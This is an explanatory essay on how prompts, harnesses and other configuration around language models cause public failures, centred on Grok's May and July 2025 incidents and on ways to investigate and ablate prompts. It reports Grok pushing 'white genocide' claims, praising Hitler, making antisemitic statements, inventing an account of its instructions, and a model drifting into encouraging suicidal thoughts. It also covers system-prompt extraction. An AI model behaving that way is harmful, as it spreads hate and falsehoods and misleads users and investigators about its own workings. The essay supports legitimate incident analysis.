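# How the configuration around an AI model can cause its worst public failures, and how to find the cause and test for it

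## The parts of an AI product and how each shapes what it says

An AI product such as a chatbot or coding agent consists of a language model, which is a neural network that continues text, and ordinary software around it. This software, called the harness or scaffold, assembles the text that goes into the model and displays, carries out or discards what comes back. The configuration is everything around the model that affects its output. It includes the harness, written instructions, stored memories, retrieved documents, tools, settings, and the rule that chooses which model handles each request.

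An operator can rewrite an AI product's instructions in minutes, without retraining the model. So when a product that behaved well one day turns abusive the next, it is natural to suspect the configuration, and companies often blame it. xAI did so after its chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts on X in July 2025. Such an explanation may be right, but to check it, an investigator has to know which parts the product has and how a few words in one of them could have so large an effect.

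### One message, from the user to the reply

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a message through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a programmer's own computer. The user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model receives this request at the end of a long list of other items. The list starts with a system message, whose content OpenAI's server controls. It continues with the tool definitions, the main instructions, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any instructions that the user or the project keeps on file, and a note of the current folder.

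An investigator who reads only the code on the user's machine will miss the server's part of the text. Comparing models can also mislead, because OpenAI bundles different default instructions with different models. A person who switches Codex to another model also switches the instructions, perhaps without knowing it.

Every item carries a label for its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, distinguishes messages from OpenAI itself (system), the builder of the application (developer), the end user, the model (assistant) and tools. If instructions conflict, OpenAI's outrank the developer's, and the developer's outrank the user's. The application sets these labels, not the model, so a developer can fill the assistant's earlier turns with words the model never produced. Users normally see none of the system or developer text,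 and developers may not know what OpenAI's system messages contain, or that they exist.

The operator's standing instructions are usually called the system prompt. Most of the text is closer to a manual than to a statement of character. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) sorted the words of 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, and put about 58% under tools and operating procedure, 5% under safety policy and 3% under identity or persona. These shares are rough, because the sorting program agreed with reference labels on only 35 of 48 test passages. The evidence on length is stronger. For five Claude models, the prompts Anthropic publishes averaged about 3,000 words, while their leaked counterparts averaged about 20,000. Patsakis and colleagues could not verify the leaked texts, but in four of the five pairs most of the published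 text appears word for word in the leaked one.

A chat product also adds memory and retrieved text. Memory is a store of notes from earlier conversations, and the harness pastes some of them into the new one. Retrieved text is whatever the harness looks up, such as search results, a company's help pages or, for a bot on a social network, the thread it is about to join. The harness also resends the conversation so far with every new message, since the model retains nothing from one call to the next. All of this together is the context, and its maximum length is the context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the harness has to cut or condense some of it. Codex replaces the old items with a shorter list. ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, cuts the history to keep the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know which parts are left, and a correction from an hour ago may be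 gone.

The software breaks the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws something other than the most likely token. The output may be a finished reply or a request to use a tool. In Bolin's example, the model first produces a command to print the README. Codex runs the command, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Tool calls can also bring in text from web pages and other files, and one request can set off hundreds of these rounds. OpenAI gives instructions in tool output no authority, but the text still affects everything the model generates afterwards.

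Filters usually run last, though some act on the user's message before the model runs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists monitoring, policy enforcement, memory and users' custom instructions among the product layers outside the model. If a filter has been blocking one reply in a thousand and then breaks, the public starts to see replies that the model was producing all along. The harness then delivers the answer to one person in a chat window or, if the product is a bot on a social network, to the public.

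### Base model and deployed model

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well how the documents in a huge collection continue. Anthropic likens the result, called the base model, to an extremely sophisticated autocomplete. Predicting text this well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that to continue an argument on a web forum, a network has to model the people in it, including their goals and ways of writing. Given the right opening, the base model will continue a text the way a physicist, a bored teenager or a troll would.

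In fine-tuning, also called post-training, developers train the network further, mostly on dialogues between a user and an assistant. They supply example answers, or they score the network's own answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This score is called the reward signal. The deployed model is the fixed set of weights that a product then runs.

"The model" can mean either the base model or the deployed model, and only the second includes fine-tuning. Suppose a company fine-tunes its chatbot again to make it more engaging, and the chatbot starts to flatter users' delusions. The claim "It was not the model" is true of the base model, which didn't change, but false of the deployed model, whose weights did. If the company had only edited the system prompt, the claim would be true in both senses, at least as an account of what changed. It is useful to ask whether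 the product ran the same weights before and after the trouble began.

In practice, the effects of weights and configuration overlap a little. Osmani (2026) notes in *Agent Harness Engineering* that companies now fine-tune models inside a particular harness. The model becomes good at using that harness's tools, but a later edit to a tool can cause strange regressions. Osmani writes from a practitioner's experience and offers no controlled test. If the observation is right, a change to the harness can expose a habit that fine-tuning put into the weights. Context can also produce some of the same effects as fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's question made a base model behave like a rudimentary assistant.

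### The same weights under two configurations

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, use a notation that keeps the parts separate. Let M be the deployed model, c the context and y a piece of output. The model assigns every possible output a probability M(y | c), read as "the probability of y given c", and the product draws one y from that distribution. H is the harness, and H[M], the harness running that model, is the system that the public meets. At step t the harness builds the context from the task g, the observations o up to that point and the stored memory μ, and the model then produces an output:

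c_t = Context(g, o_1 … o_t, μ_t)

y_t ~ M(· | c_t)

The symbol ~ means a random draw. Context is one of six functions that Zhang and colleagues assign to the harness. The faults in the right-hand column below are invented examples.

| Function | What it does | How a fault might look from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Turns raw feedback, such as a web page or an error, into text the model can use | A confident answer based on a garbled page |
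| Context | Selects and formats instructions, history, memory and tool descriptions | Behaviour that follows an instruction the company withdrew months ago |
| Control | Manages retries, delegation and stopping | The same reply, posted forty times |
| Act | Turns the model's proposals into operations | A draft that goes out as a public post |
| Update | Saves memory and files for later steps | A joke from last week that colours every new conversation |
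| Govern | Enforces permissions, budgets and checks | An abusive reply that no filter examined |

Changing any of these does not change M. M is a fixed rule that turns each context into a distribution, so the same weights give a different distribution when c is different. An earlier answer affects the next one only if the harness copies it into the context. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this premise and is one of several 2026 studies that run different models in different harnesses to see how much each contributes.

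Because y is sampled, the same context can produce a decent answer nine times and an appalling one the tenth, so a single clean replay proves little. A more useful measure is the failure rate, the share of answers that show the behaviour under stated conditions. y is also only a proposal. If the model produces a command to delete a database, the database is deleted only if the harness lets the command through, so damage of that kind always involves both the model and the harness.

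### Why a short instruction can have a large effect

The notation permits a new context to change the output completely. It does not explain why ten words among twenty thousand should do so.

Much of the explanation seems to be that fine-tuning makes one way of speaking the default but leaves others available. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three openly available models to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and recorded their activations, the numbers the network computes while generating text. The roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters to consultants and reviewers, and each model's default assistant sat almost at the consultant end. Gemma 2 27B was the only one of the three with a public base version, and the researchers found nearly the same directions in that base model. They write that fine-tuning "only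 loosely tethers" models to the assistant.

Conversation alone could move a model away from its default. Llama 3.3 70B drifted along the axis as it talked with a simulated user in emotional distress, and it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the default. Harmful replies became rarer when Lu and colleagues confined the activations to their normal range, which suggests that the drift was a cause of the behaviour.

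Marks and colleagues build a general theory on findings like these. They propose that a model learns many personas in pretraining, that fine-tuning selects and refines one, and that cues in the context can bring out another. They are unsure how complete the theory is, and some failures are hard to fit to it. A model that says 9.11 is larger than 9.9 is probably not playing a character who believes it, and strings of near-gibberish can defeat safety training even though it is hard to imagine a persona they would persuade. They treat such cases as bugs in how the model portrays the assistant, but these could equally be cases the theory does not cover.

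Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put the selection into a formula. Treat the context as evidence about which of two manners of speaking fits, A or B. By Bayes' rule,

odds of B given the context = prior odds of B × (probability of the context under B ÷ probability of the context under A)

The prior odds come from the model's training. The bracket, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much better the context fits B. Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small fine-tuned model. They filled the context with up to 128 sample answers written in character, for example as a psychopath, and then asked a yes-or-no question. The probability of an in-character answer rose slowly at first, then sharply, then levelled off, and the fitted formula's predictions had a correlation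 of 0.98 with held-out results. The experiment used one-word answers and dozens of examples, whereas a real incident may involve one line of instruction. Applying the formula to a system prompt is therefore an extrapolation, but a natural one, since an instruction is also context.

In an invented example, a company runs a bot that replies to posts on a social network. Under the original system prompt, in an ordinary thread, the odds of an abusive reply are 1 to 10,000. Adding an instruction to match the tone of the thread and not hold back multiplies the odds by 50, and a hostile thread multiplies them by 200. The last column shows the same multipliers applied to a model with a firmer default, whose odds start at 1 to 1,000,000.

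| Instruction | Thread | Abusive replies, the bot's model | Abusive replies, firmer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| New | Ordinary | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Original | Hostile | 2% | 0.02% |
| New | Hostile | 50% | 1% |

If the company tests the new line on fifty ordinary threads, it will most likely see nothing wrong. In a hostile thread, however, half of the bot's replies are abusive. The odds of abuse have risen by the same factor of 50, but near the middle of the probability scale that factor turns a rare lapse into normal behaviour. The example assumes that the two influences multiply independently. A line about matching the tone would presumably have more effect in a hostile thread than in a friendly one, so the increase could be steeper in a real case.

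In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how short system prompts change activations inside a model. They ran 17 models with fixed weights on 100 general questions, with each of 20 short system prompts and with none, and counted the layers whose activations changed beyond a threshold. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts of about 14 tokens, such as one assigning the role of a grumpy old man, changed half the layers on average. Safety prompts of about the same length changed 7%, only slightly more than the 5% changed by near-empty prompts. The gap persisted in the two largest models, which have 70 and 72 billion parameters. Across the 17 models, the ones whose layers changed more also changed the wording of their replies more.

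Usama and Chang conclude that safety instructions are easy to get around because the network barely acts on them. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because a rule about harmful requests would have little effect on the harmless questions they used. Their finding that persona lines have the deepest effect is better supported. Patsakis and colleagues found that identity and persona lines make up about 3% of the text in system prompts, so a reviewer who divides attention equally among paragraphs will give these lines very little of it.

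### What counts as a configuration failure

A configuration failure is one that disappears when the operator restores the earlier configuration without changing the weights. In symbols, H_new[M] shows the behaviour and H_old[M] does not, for the same model M. This identifies what changed but does not show that the model was sound.

In the invented case, the company deletes the new line and abuse in hostile threads falls from 50% of replies to 2%. The failure meets the definition, and the company can truthfully report that an instruction triggered it. But the firmer model, given the same bad line and hostile thread, would have produced abuse in only 1% of replies. Nearly all the harm depended on the model's default behavior being easy to override, and the 2% rate existed before anyone changed the prompt.

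"Disappears" has to mean that the failure rate over many replies returns to its earlier level, because a single clean replay proves little. The definition also assumes that an earlier configuration worked, so it cannot classify a product that misbehaved from its first day. It excludes a new round of fine-tuning, because undoing that round changes the model, M. Routing is harder to classify. It is part of the configuration, but a routing change can send the same message to different weights, in which case restoring the old route also changes the model.

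## Establishing what the system was running when it failed

To call something a configuration failure, an investigator has to compare the product that misbehaved with the product that ran before it. Records of both can disappear within hours of the first complaint, as operators overwrite prompts, delete embarrassing posts and switch traffic to other models. The investigator's first step is therefore to preserve the evidence, before theorizing about the cause.

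### The order of work

1. Save the outputs. Keep each bad reply with the whole thread above it, the time, the account that asked, and the app or website where it appeared. Keep some normal replies from the same hours too, because the eventual explanation has to account for them as well.
2. Fix when the behaviour began and ended. Find the last good reply and the first bad one, then do the same for the end. Record the times in UTC.
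3. List every change to the prompt, code, settings and weights in that window. Start the list well before the first bad reply, since a change that reaches users gradually can take days to show. Several changes may also overlap, as they did in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and then no single entry will match the symptoms.
4. Recover the exact context behind the bad replies. The prompt file in the company's code is only one part of it.
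5. Reproduce the failure. Send the recovered context to the same weights with the same settings, many times, and then do it again with the earlier configuration. If 2% of replies went wrong, fifty replays have a 36% chance of showing nothing. It takes about 150 to bring that chance below 5%.

Outsiders such as journalists and customers can't see the list of changes or the recovered context, but they can test the product while the fault lasts. They can ask about unrelated subjects, try a new account, and compare the website with the API, the interface through which programmers send requests to a model from their own software. Results without the fault are as useful as results with it. The OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Grok produced gibberish, mainly on the Grok Lite web platform. This pattern suggests a cause in Grok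 Lite's own software or settings, unless Grok Lite also runs its own model.

### Grok's "white genocide" replies

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up South Africa in its replies on X. People there tag the chatbot in posts, often to ask whether something is true. That day, many of them got a discussion of "white genocide", the unfounded claim that South Africa's white farmers face an organised campaign of killing.

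When a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics, it gave them and then added several sentences on farm attacks and the song "Kill the Boer", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* Another user asked about a pitcher's pay and got a reply that did not mention baseball, which Czopek (2025) reproduces in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). Gizmodo reporters got the same result when they asked the question under a comedy writer's 2024 post about a puppy. CNBC obtained such replies from several accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025).

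These simple tests rule out two possible causes. A post about a puppy contains nothing about South Africa, so the thread had not introduced the subject. Several accounts were affected, so one user's stored memories or custom instructions could not be the cause. The replies also made nearly identical points each time, although a chatbot's answers normally vary, so Golbeck concluded that somebody had hard-coded the response.

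Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, gave 404 Media another reason to suspect the system prompt. He argued that altered weights would have affected only relevant questions, and that altering them would have taken much longer. The argument is good but not conclusive, because a botched round of fine-tuning can make a model apply a new pattern everywhere, as Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech pointed out in the same article. Riedl also recalled Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in answers to unrelated questions. Anthropic had made it by finding and amplifying the features inside the network that represent the bridge. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that this is far more work than editing a prompt. David Harris, a lecturer at Berkeley, suggested to CNN (2025) that outsiders might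 have "poisoned" the system by flooding it with posts.

The replies stopped within hours, which makes poisoned training data unlikely, because cleaning up the data and retraining would have taken far longer. A bad round of fine-tuning remained possible, since an operator who has kept the old weights can restore them quickly. The evidence available outside xAI therefore suggested a recent change that the company could undo quickly, most probably an instruction.

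xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday, in a statement that VentureBeat printed in full. At about 3:15 AM "PST" on 14 May, according to the company, someone made an unauthorised modification to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X. The change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and bypassed the existing review process for prompt edits. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

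This account fits the outside tests and gives a product, a layer and a time. But xAI did not publish the text of the change, identify who made it or explain how it got past review. The time is also ambiguous, because California is on daylight saving time in May, so 3:15 PST, taken literally, was 4:15 on local clocks. According to press reports, the flood of replies came in the afternoon. People may have been slow to notice, or a second change later in the day may have made the replies much more common. Finding the first bad reply would help to settle this, but many of the replies have since disappeared from X.

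The missing text matters most for deciding how much the model contributed. The edit may have told Grok to raise the subject whatever the question, and the model followed that instruction. Or it may have told Grok how to answer questions about South Africa, and the model applied it to questions about baseball and puppies. Golbeck guessed that someone had made a mistake and the response came up far more often than intended, which fits the second explanation. xAI's statement is compatible with both. With the text, the company could test both explanations by running the same instruction on other models and counting how often each one strayed from the question.

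### Asking the chatbot

Many people tried to find the cause by asking Grok. Its answer to Fortune (2025) was that it was following an instruction from its creators at xAI. On Wednesday its answer to CNBC was that it appeared to have such an instruction, but by Thursday morning it denied having one. The fix may explain part of that reversal. More seriously, Wednesday's replies cited X posts and news reports about Grok's own malfunction. The harness had evidently supplied this public speculation as context, and the model repeated it as a confession, so a reporter who quoted the confession as confirmation would partly have been quoting other reporters.

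Grok gave the most detailed account of its instructions to Zeynep Tufekci, a professor at Princeton. It purported to quote "verbatim" an instruction to accept the narrative of white genocide as real and to reflect this even in answers to unrelated queries. Tufekci warned that the model might have invented the instruction. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought that it had, according to Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*. Fraser suspected a separate component that searches the web and X, writes a "Post Analysis" and inserts this into the chatbot's context. If he was right, the main system prompt did not contain the instruction, and even a perfect copy of it would have misled investigators. xAI's phrase "the Grok response bot's prompt" does not clearly rule this out. The alleged wording also fits the behaviour only loosely, since the replies quoted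 in the press mostly called the claim debated, and some cited official data or court rulings against it.

A model's account of its instructions can still be right, because the system prompt is part of its context and the model can copy it out. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation, and the reasoning it displayed mentioned an instruction to ignore sources that named Elon Musk or Donald Trump. Czopek recounts that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, then confirmed that an employee had changed the prompt.

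A chatbot's account of its system prompt is therefore a lead to check. One way to check it is to ask for the prompt repeatedly in new conversations, with search switched off and the question worded differently each time. A real prompt should come back in almost the same words, while an invented one will probably vary. Even matching answers don't prove that the chatbot was using that prompt when it produced the reply under investigation. When a user extracted what looked like a system prompt from Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) could not tell whether it was Heavy's own prompt or the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy might have found by searching.

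### Published and leaked prompts

The prompts that xAI put on GitHub after the May episode are better evidence for some purposes, but they cannot be used to establish what ran on 14 May, because xAI had already dealt with the fault when it published them.

The published prompts were still incomplete two months later. When Grok posted antisemitic replies in July, Willison's best guess was that two lines in the published prompt were to blame, one of which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI then blamed different text, including the line "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison searched the history of the published prompts and found that they had never included this line. xAI was updating the public files by hand, and Willison recommended automatically publishing each new prompt when it goes live. Until a company does this, the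 date on a public file shows when the company published the text, which may not be when the product began to use it.

Even an accurate copy of a prompt goes out of date quickly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) documents edits to the prompt for X's "Ask Grok" function on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025. A copy saved on 12 July would therefore differ from the prompt behind a reply from 8 July.

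Leaked prompts are harder still to check. Of the 407 files that Patsakis and colleagues studied, 341 had no near-duplicate in another collection to check them against. Leaks are also a poor guide to what changed between releases. Anthropic's official Claude Sonnet prompts gained or lost about 1,300 words on average from one release to the next, while the average in a series of leaked Claude prompts was about 15,000. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the gap to unstable leak records and warn against reading it as a history of edits. Some of the gap may be real, since the official versions omit most of the tool instructions, but an investigator who compared two leaks could easily find thousands of words of apparent changes that were never made.

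### One model name, different systems

An outsider who gives up on the prompts and tests the model directly through the API may still get results that don't apply to the website. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) measured the difference between the API and the website from October 2025 to February 2026, after one of them had seen Grok on X cite Frank Salter, a writer popular on the far right, as a valid reference.

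They asked models from Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google to rate a statement's scientific reliability from 0 to 100 and to output only the number. The target statement imitated Salter's argument. It began with accepted ideas about why animals help their relatives and ended with the claim that migration and mixing create pressure to keep populations distinct, which mainstream evolutionary biology rejects. To check that the models knew basic biology, they also included two control statements, a true one on natural selection and a false one on the inheritance of acquired traits. The models passed this check at every date and on both interfaces, with mean scores of 95 to 100 for the true statement and 0 to 5 for the false one.

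Scripts sent each prompt to the API 20 to 30 times per condition, in random order and at temperature 0. The researchers tested the free web versions by hand, using two accounts per model and a new chat for each run. They took four snapshots. The first two, from 27 October to 3 November and from 8 to 11 November, covered four models. The third, on 23 and 24 November, covered 20 versions by API and eight on the web. The last, on 14 and 15 February, covered 24 by API and nine on the web.

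| Model name | Snapshot | Mean score, API | Mean score, web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27 October to 3 November | 24.8 | 33.2 (from 10 to 92) |
| Grok 4 | 8 to 11 November | 24.8 | 71.0 (from 70 to 75) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 23 to 24 November | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 14 to 15 February | 75.0 | 5.5 (13 of 15 runs gave 0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 to 15 February | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 to 15 February | 20.0 | 20.6 |

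Within two weeks, Grok 4 on the web went from giving scattered answers to consistently endorsing the claim, while its API score stayed the same. xAI documented no change. Scarso and colleagues call it a silent patch and note that on 7 November Musk reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts. But in their API runs later that month, Grok 4 Fast, a different model, scored exactly 70 every time. xAI may instead have started sending web users to a Fast model under the old name, which would mean different weights.

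The February mean of 5.5 comes from thirteen zeros, a 40 and a 42, and in one run the model printed 40 and then 0. Two other Grok versions on the web gave moderate scores and no zeros. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown, so it would be wrong to report that Grok on the web had come to reject the claim.

Other companies' products also differed between interfaces. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the statement in all 15 web runs but rated it 25 in all 20 API runs. Even at temperature 0, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs and answered in the other 14. The team also tried OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, but dropped it because scores differed by up to 10 points from those on the companies' own APIs.

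A single setting can matter as much as the interface. According to Willison, Grok 4 Fast uses the same weights whether or not it reasons before answering, and a parameter in the request turns reasoning on or off. In November, it scored 70 through the API with reasoning off and 54 with it on.

The study covers one subject and one wording of it. The web runs were done by hand at temperatures the companies chose, so some of the extra scatter may be ordinary sampling variation. Scarso and colleagues describe the November change as happening overnight, but five days separate the end of the first snapshot from the start of the second. They had no internal documents and could only infer causes. They conclude that a model's stance on such claims comes from its deployment configuration and not from the model itself. But the API scores suggest that the model matters too. Grok 4.1 Fast scored about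 75 in both November and February, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 15 both times. Differences that steady probably come at least partly from the weights, although a company can also add hidden instructions to its API.

The study does establish that a model name alone does not identify a system. "Grok 4.1 Fast gave this answer" is incomplete without the interface, the date and the settings. Only the company can supply the prompt and the exact weights.

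### The incident record

Public databases sort AI incidents into categories that help people count them but don't give enough detail to rerun one. The OECD's *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* (2025) classifies the May episode by industry, affected groups, type of harm and the system's task. The AI Incident Database classifies Grok's July posts as unintentional and post-deployment. The table lists what a usable record has to contain and how much of it xAI's statement and the press reports provide for May 2025.

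| Entry | What it should contain | Grok, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Bad and normal replies with their threads, accounts, interface and times | Screenshots and quotations; many originals deleted |
| Start and end | Last good and first bad reply, and the same for the end | A time for the prompt change, but no first bad reply |
| Model | Exact identifier of the weights, and any routing rule | Missing |
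| Context | Complete input for a sample of replies, with the version of each prompt | Missing, apart from text that Grok may have invented |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning mode, tools and filters | Missing |
| Changes | Every change in the window: its text, its author, when it went live and for how many users | One change, without text or author |
| Replays | Number of runs and failures under the old and new configurations | Informal tests by outsiders during the fault |
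| Sources | Whether each entry rests on logs, tests, a company statement or inference | Readers have to work it out |

The last entry is easy to skip, but it matters because people soon attach explanations to the wrong event. Neumann and colleagues write that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" to the system prompt for Grok's hate speech in July 2025, but xAI gave that explanation for the May incident. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the company blamed the July incident on an update to "an upstream code path".

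## Testing the written instructions

After recovering the prompt and reproducing the bad replies, an investigator still has to find out which instructions matter. A long prompt may contain hundreds, most of them probably harmless. The usual method is ablation, which means removing one element at a time to see which one the behaviour depends on. xAI did this after Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 and blamed three lines. Ablation can miss things, which limits how much that result proves.

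### Removing lines singly and in pairs

Testers can start by collecting conversations that went wrong, preferably dozens of different ones, and cutting each off just before the bad reply. They then give these to the model many times with the full prompt and count the bad replies. Next, they delete one line of the prompt, repeat the whole set and count again, putting that line back before deleting the next. Whoever judges the replies should follow one written rule throughout and should not know which version of the prompt produced each reply.

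Large effects take fewer replies to detect than small ones. If deleting a line cuts the failure rate from 50% to 25%, a test with about 55 replies per version will detect the difference four times out of five. Detecting a drop from 4% to 2% equally reliably takes about 1,100 replies per version. Both figures assume independent replies, and an investigator learns less from fifty replays of one thread than from one reply to each of fifty threads.

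Removing one line at a time can give misleading results even with many replays. In the invented example below, a prompt contains a line about being blunt and a line about matching the user's tone. The percentages are failure rates for two different bots.

| Lines in the prompt | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 40% |
| Bluntness only | 2% | 39% |
| Tone only | 2% | 38% |
| Neither | 2% | 2% |

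Bot A turns abusive only when both lines are present. Removing either one stops the abuse, so each looks like the whole cause, and testers can't tell from single removals that the lines act together. Adding each line on its own to a clean prompt wouldn't trigger the abuse. For bot B, either line is enough, so the abuse stops only when both are removed. Testers who remove one line at a time would wrongly conclude that neither line is responsible.

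Investigators therefore remove pairs as well. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 55 for 11 lines to 231 for 22. If each of 231 comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about a dozen will produce one, so any pair that stands out needs a second test on new conversations.

### Taking apart a real prompt

*Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) did this with Claude Code's system prompt. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and found 22 that could be removed without breaking the tools or the security rules. Each of the 22 had a test message and a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model followed that block. Mason first removed the blocks one by one, then tested pairs using a covering array, a compact set of prompt versions that covers every pair without a separate version for each.

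The study tested four models with the system prompt in four languages, while the users' messages stayed in English. With the English prompt, removing any block lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's average score for following the instructions. The largest drop, 0.140, came from removing a ban on estimating how long work would take. That block also appeared in 15 of the 20 strongest pairs. With the Spanish prompt, removing the same block raised the average score by 0.078, and removing most of the other blocks also raised it.

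Results also differed between models. On a block governing what the agent may do while committing code (saving a set of changes), Haiku scored 1.00 in English and 0.00 in Mandarin, while Gemini Flash 2.0 scored 0.00 in English and 1.00 in Mandarin. An ablation therefore shows a line's effect only in that prompt and on that model, which matters for the Grok dispute.

Mason thinks commands carry a different social force in different languages. When Mason rewrote three Spanish commands as plain statements, such as one saying that a tool is available, removing pairs of blocks began to hurt instead of help, and the effect of some blocks Mason had not changed also reversed. The theory may be right, but the evidence is thin. Mason ran each test three times, tested pairs only on Haiku, and did not have native speakers check the machine translations. Haiku also judged some of its own answers, and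 Mason gives the number of these tests as seven in one place and eighteen in another. With so few runs, an average shift of 0.07 could easily be noise.

In another experiment, Mason padded the Mandarin prompt, which was less than half as long as the English one, with neutral filler to see whether length explained the differences in results. On the whole it didn't, but some individual scores changed sharply. Haiku's score for handing complex questions to a helper agent fell from 1.0 to 0.28, and Gemini's score for communicating in plain text rose from 0 to 1. So deleting a line may change behaviour merely by making the prompt shorter. A careful ablation therefore includes a version that replaces the suspect line with a harmless sentence of the same length.

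### Grok's posts of 8 July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Elon Musk, who founded xAI, announced that the company had improved Grok significantly. According to xAI, an update to code upstream of the Grok bot on X went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours.

Maginative describes some of what followed. A user asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot. Grok named "Cindy Steinberg", claimed she was celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and added an antisemitic catchphrase about her surname. Asked what it meant, Grok replied that people with such surnames keep turning up in anti-white activism. Asked which historical figure would deal best with "anti-white hate", it named Adolf Hitler and described camps with approval. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a version of Hitler in the video game Wolfenstein 3D. Turkey blocked some of Grok's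 content because Grok had insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over remarks about Polish politicians.

*No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the Steinberg account as a troll's invention with stolen and AI-generated photos. Several users pointed out Grok's mistake. CBS News reports that Grok acknowledged it more than once but kept making antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation. A correction in the context evidently did not outweigh the rest of the context.

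xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 pm Pacific on 8 July. That day it also announced that it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts. This was probably a new filter, and it complicates the evidence, because a filter could make later replies look clean whether or not anyone had found the cause.

The full explanation came on 12 July. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces it. The update had caused the software to append a set of old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. Unlike after the May incident, when Grok kept raising "white genocide", xAI published the text. It has eleven lines. Staff ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and found three responsible:

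- The first told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people.
- The second told it to pick up the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them in its reply.
- The third told it to answer as a human would, keep the exchange engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

The eight lines that xAI did not blame included instructions to distrust mainstream authority, to mention any news or backstory related to the post, and to leave out links. xAI then deleted the whole set and replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the problem, to confirm that it was gone.

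This is the right kind of test, and few companies have published as much about a failure. But xAI didn't publish failure rates, the number of replays or the combinations it tried, so readers can't tell whether one of the three lines was enough or all three were needed. They also can't tell whether xAI turned off the new filter for the replays, which it would have to do for the result to mean much.

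### From a hostile thread to a hostile answer

When someone tags Grok, the harness puts the thread into the model's context. The second line made the thread's tone the standard for the reply. This is harmless in a thread about gardening, but in a thread where people trade slurs, the instruction amounts to a request for more of the same. The third line probably made things worse, because a bot that has to match a hateful post without repeating it has to add something new in the same spirit. Grok's reply then became part of the thread, so the model received the next question with a hateful answer from Grok already above it.

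xAI's own explanation is close to this. The company wrote that the lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to engage the user, and to reinforce whatever leanings were already in the thread, including hate speech.

A thread in thezvi's post shows how such an exchange escalates. It began with a viral post saying that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know", without saying what. A user asked Grok what was meant, and Grok named ideological bias, propaganda and anti-white stereotypes. Someone asked whether this was true, and Grok said it was. The next user asked whether a particular group was behind it, and Grok answered that Jewish executives still dominate the major studios. Nobody in the quoted thread had mentioned Jews before that. thezvi presents this exchange as coming before the worst posts, and the timestamps would show whether it also came before 11 pm on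 7 July. If it did, the three lines cannot have caused it, and something else had already made Grok easy to lead.

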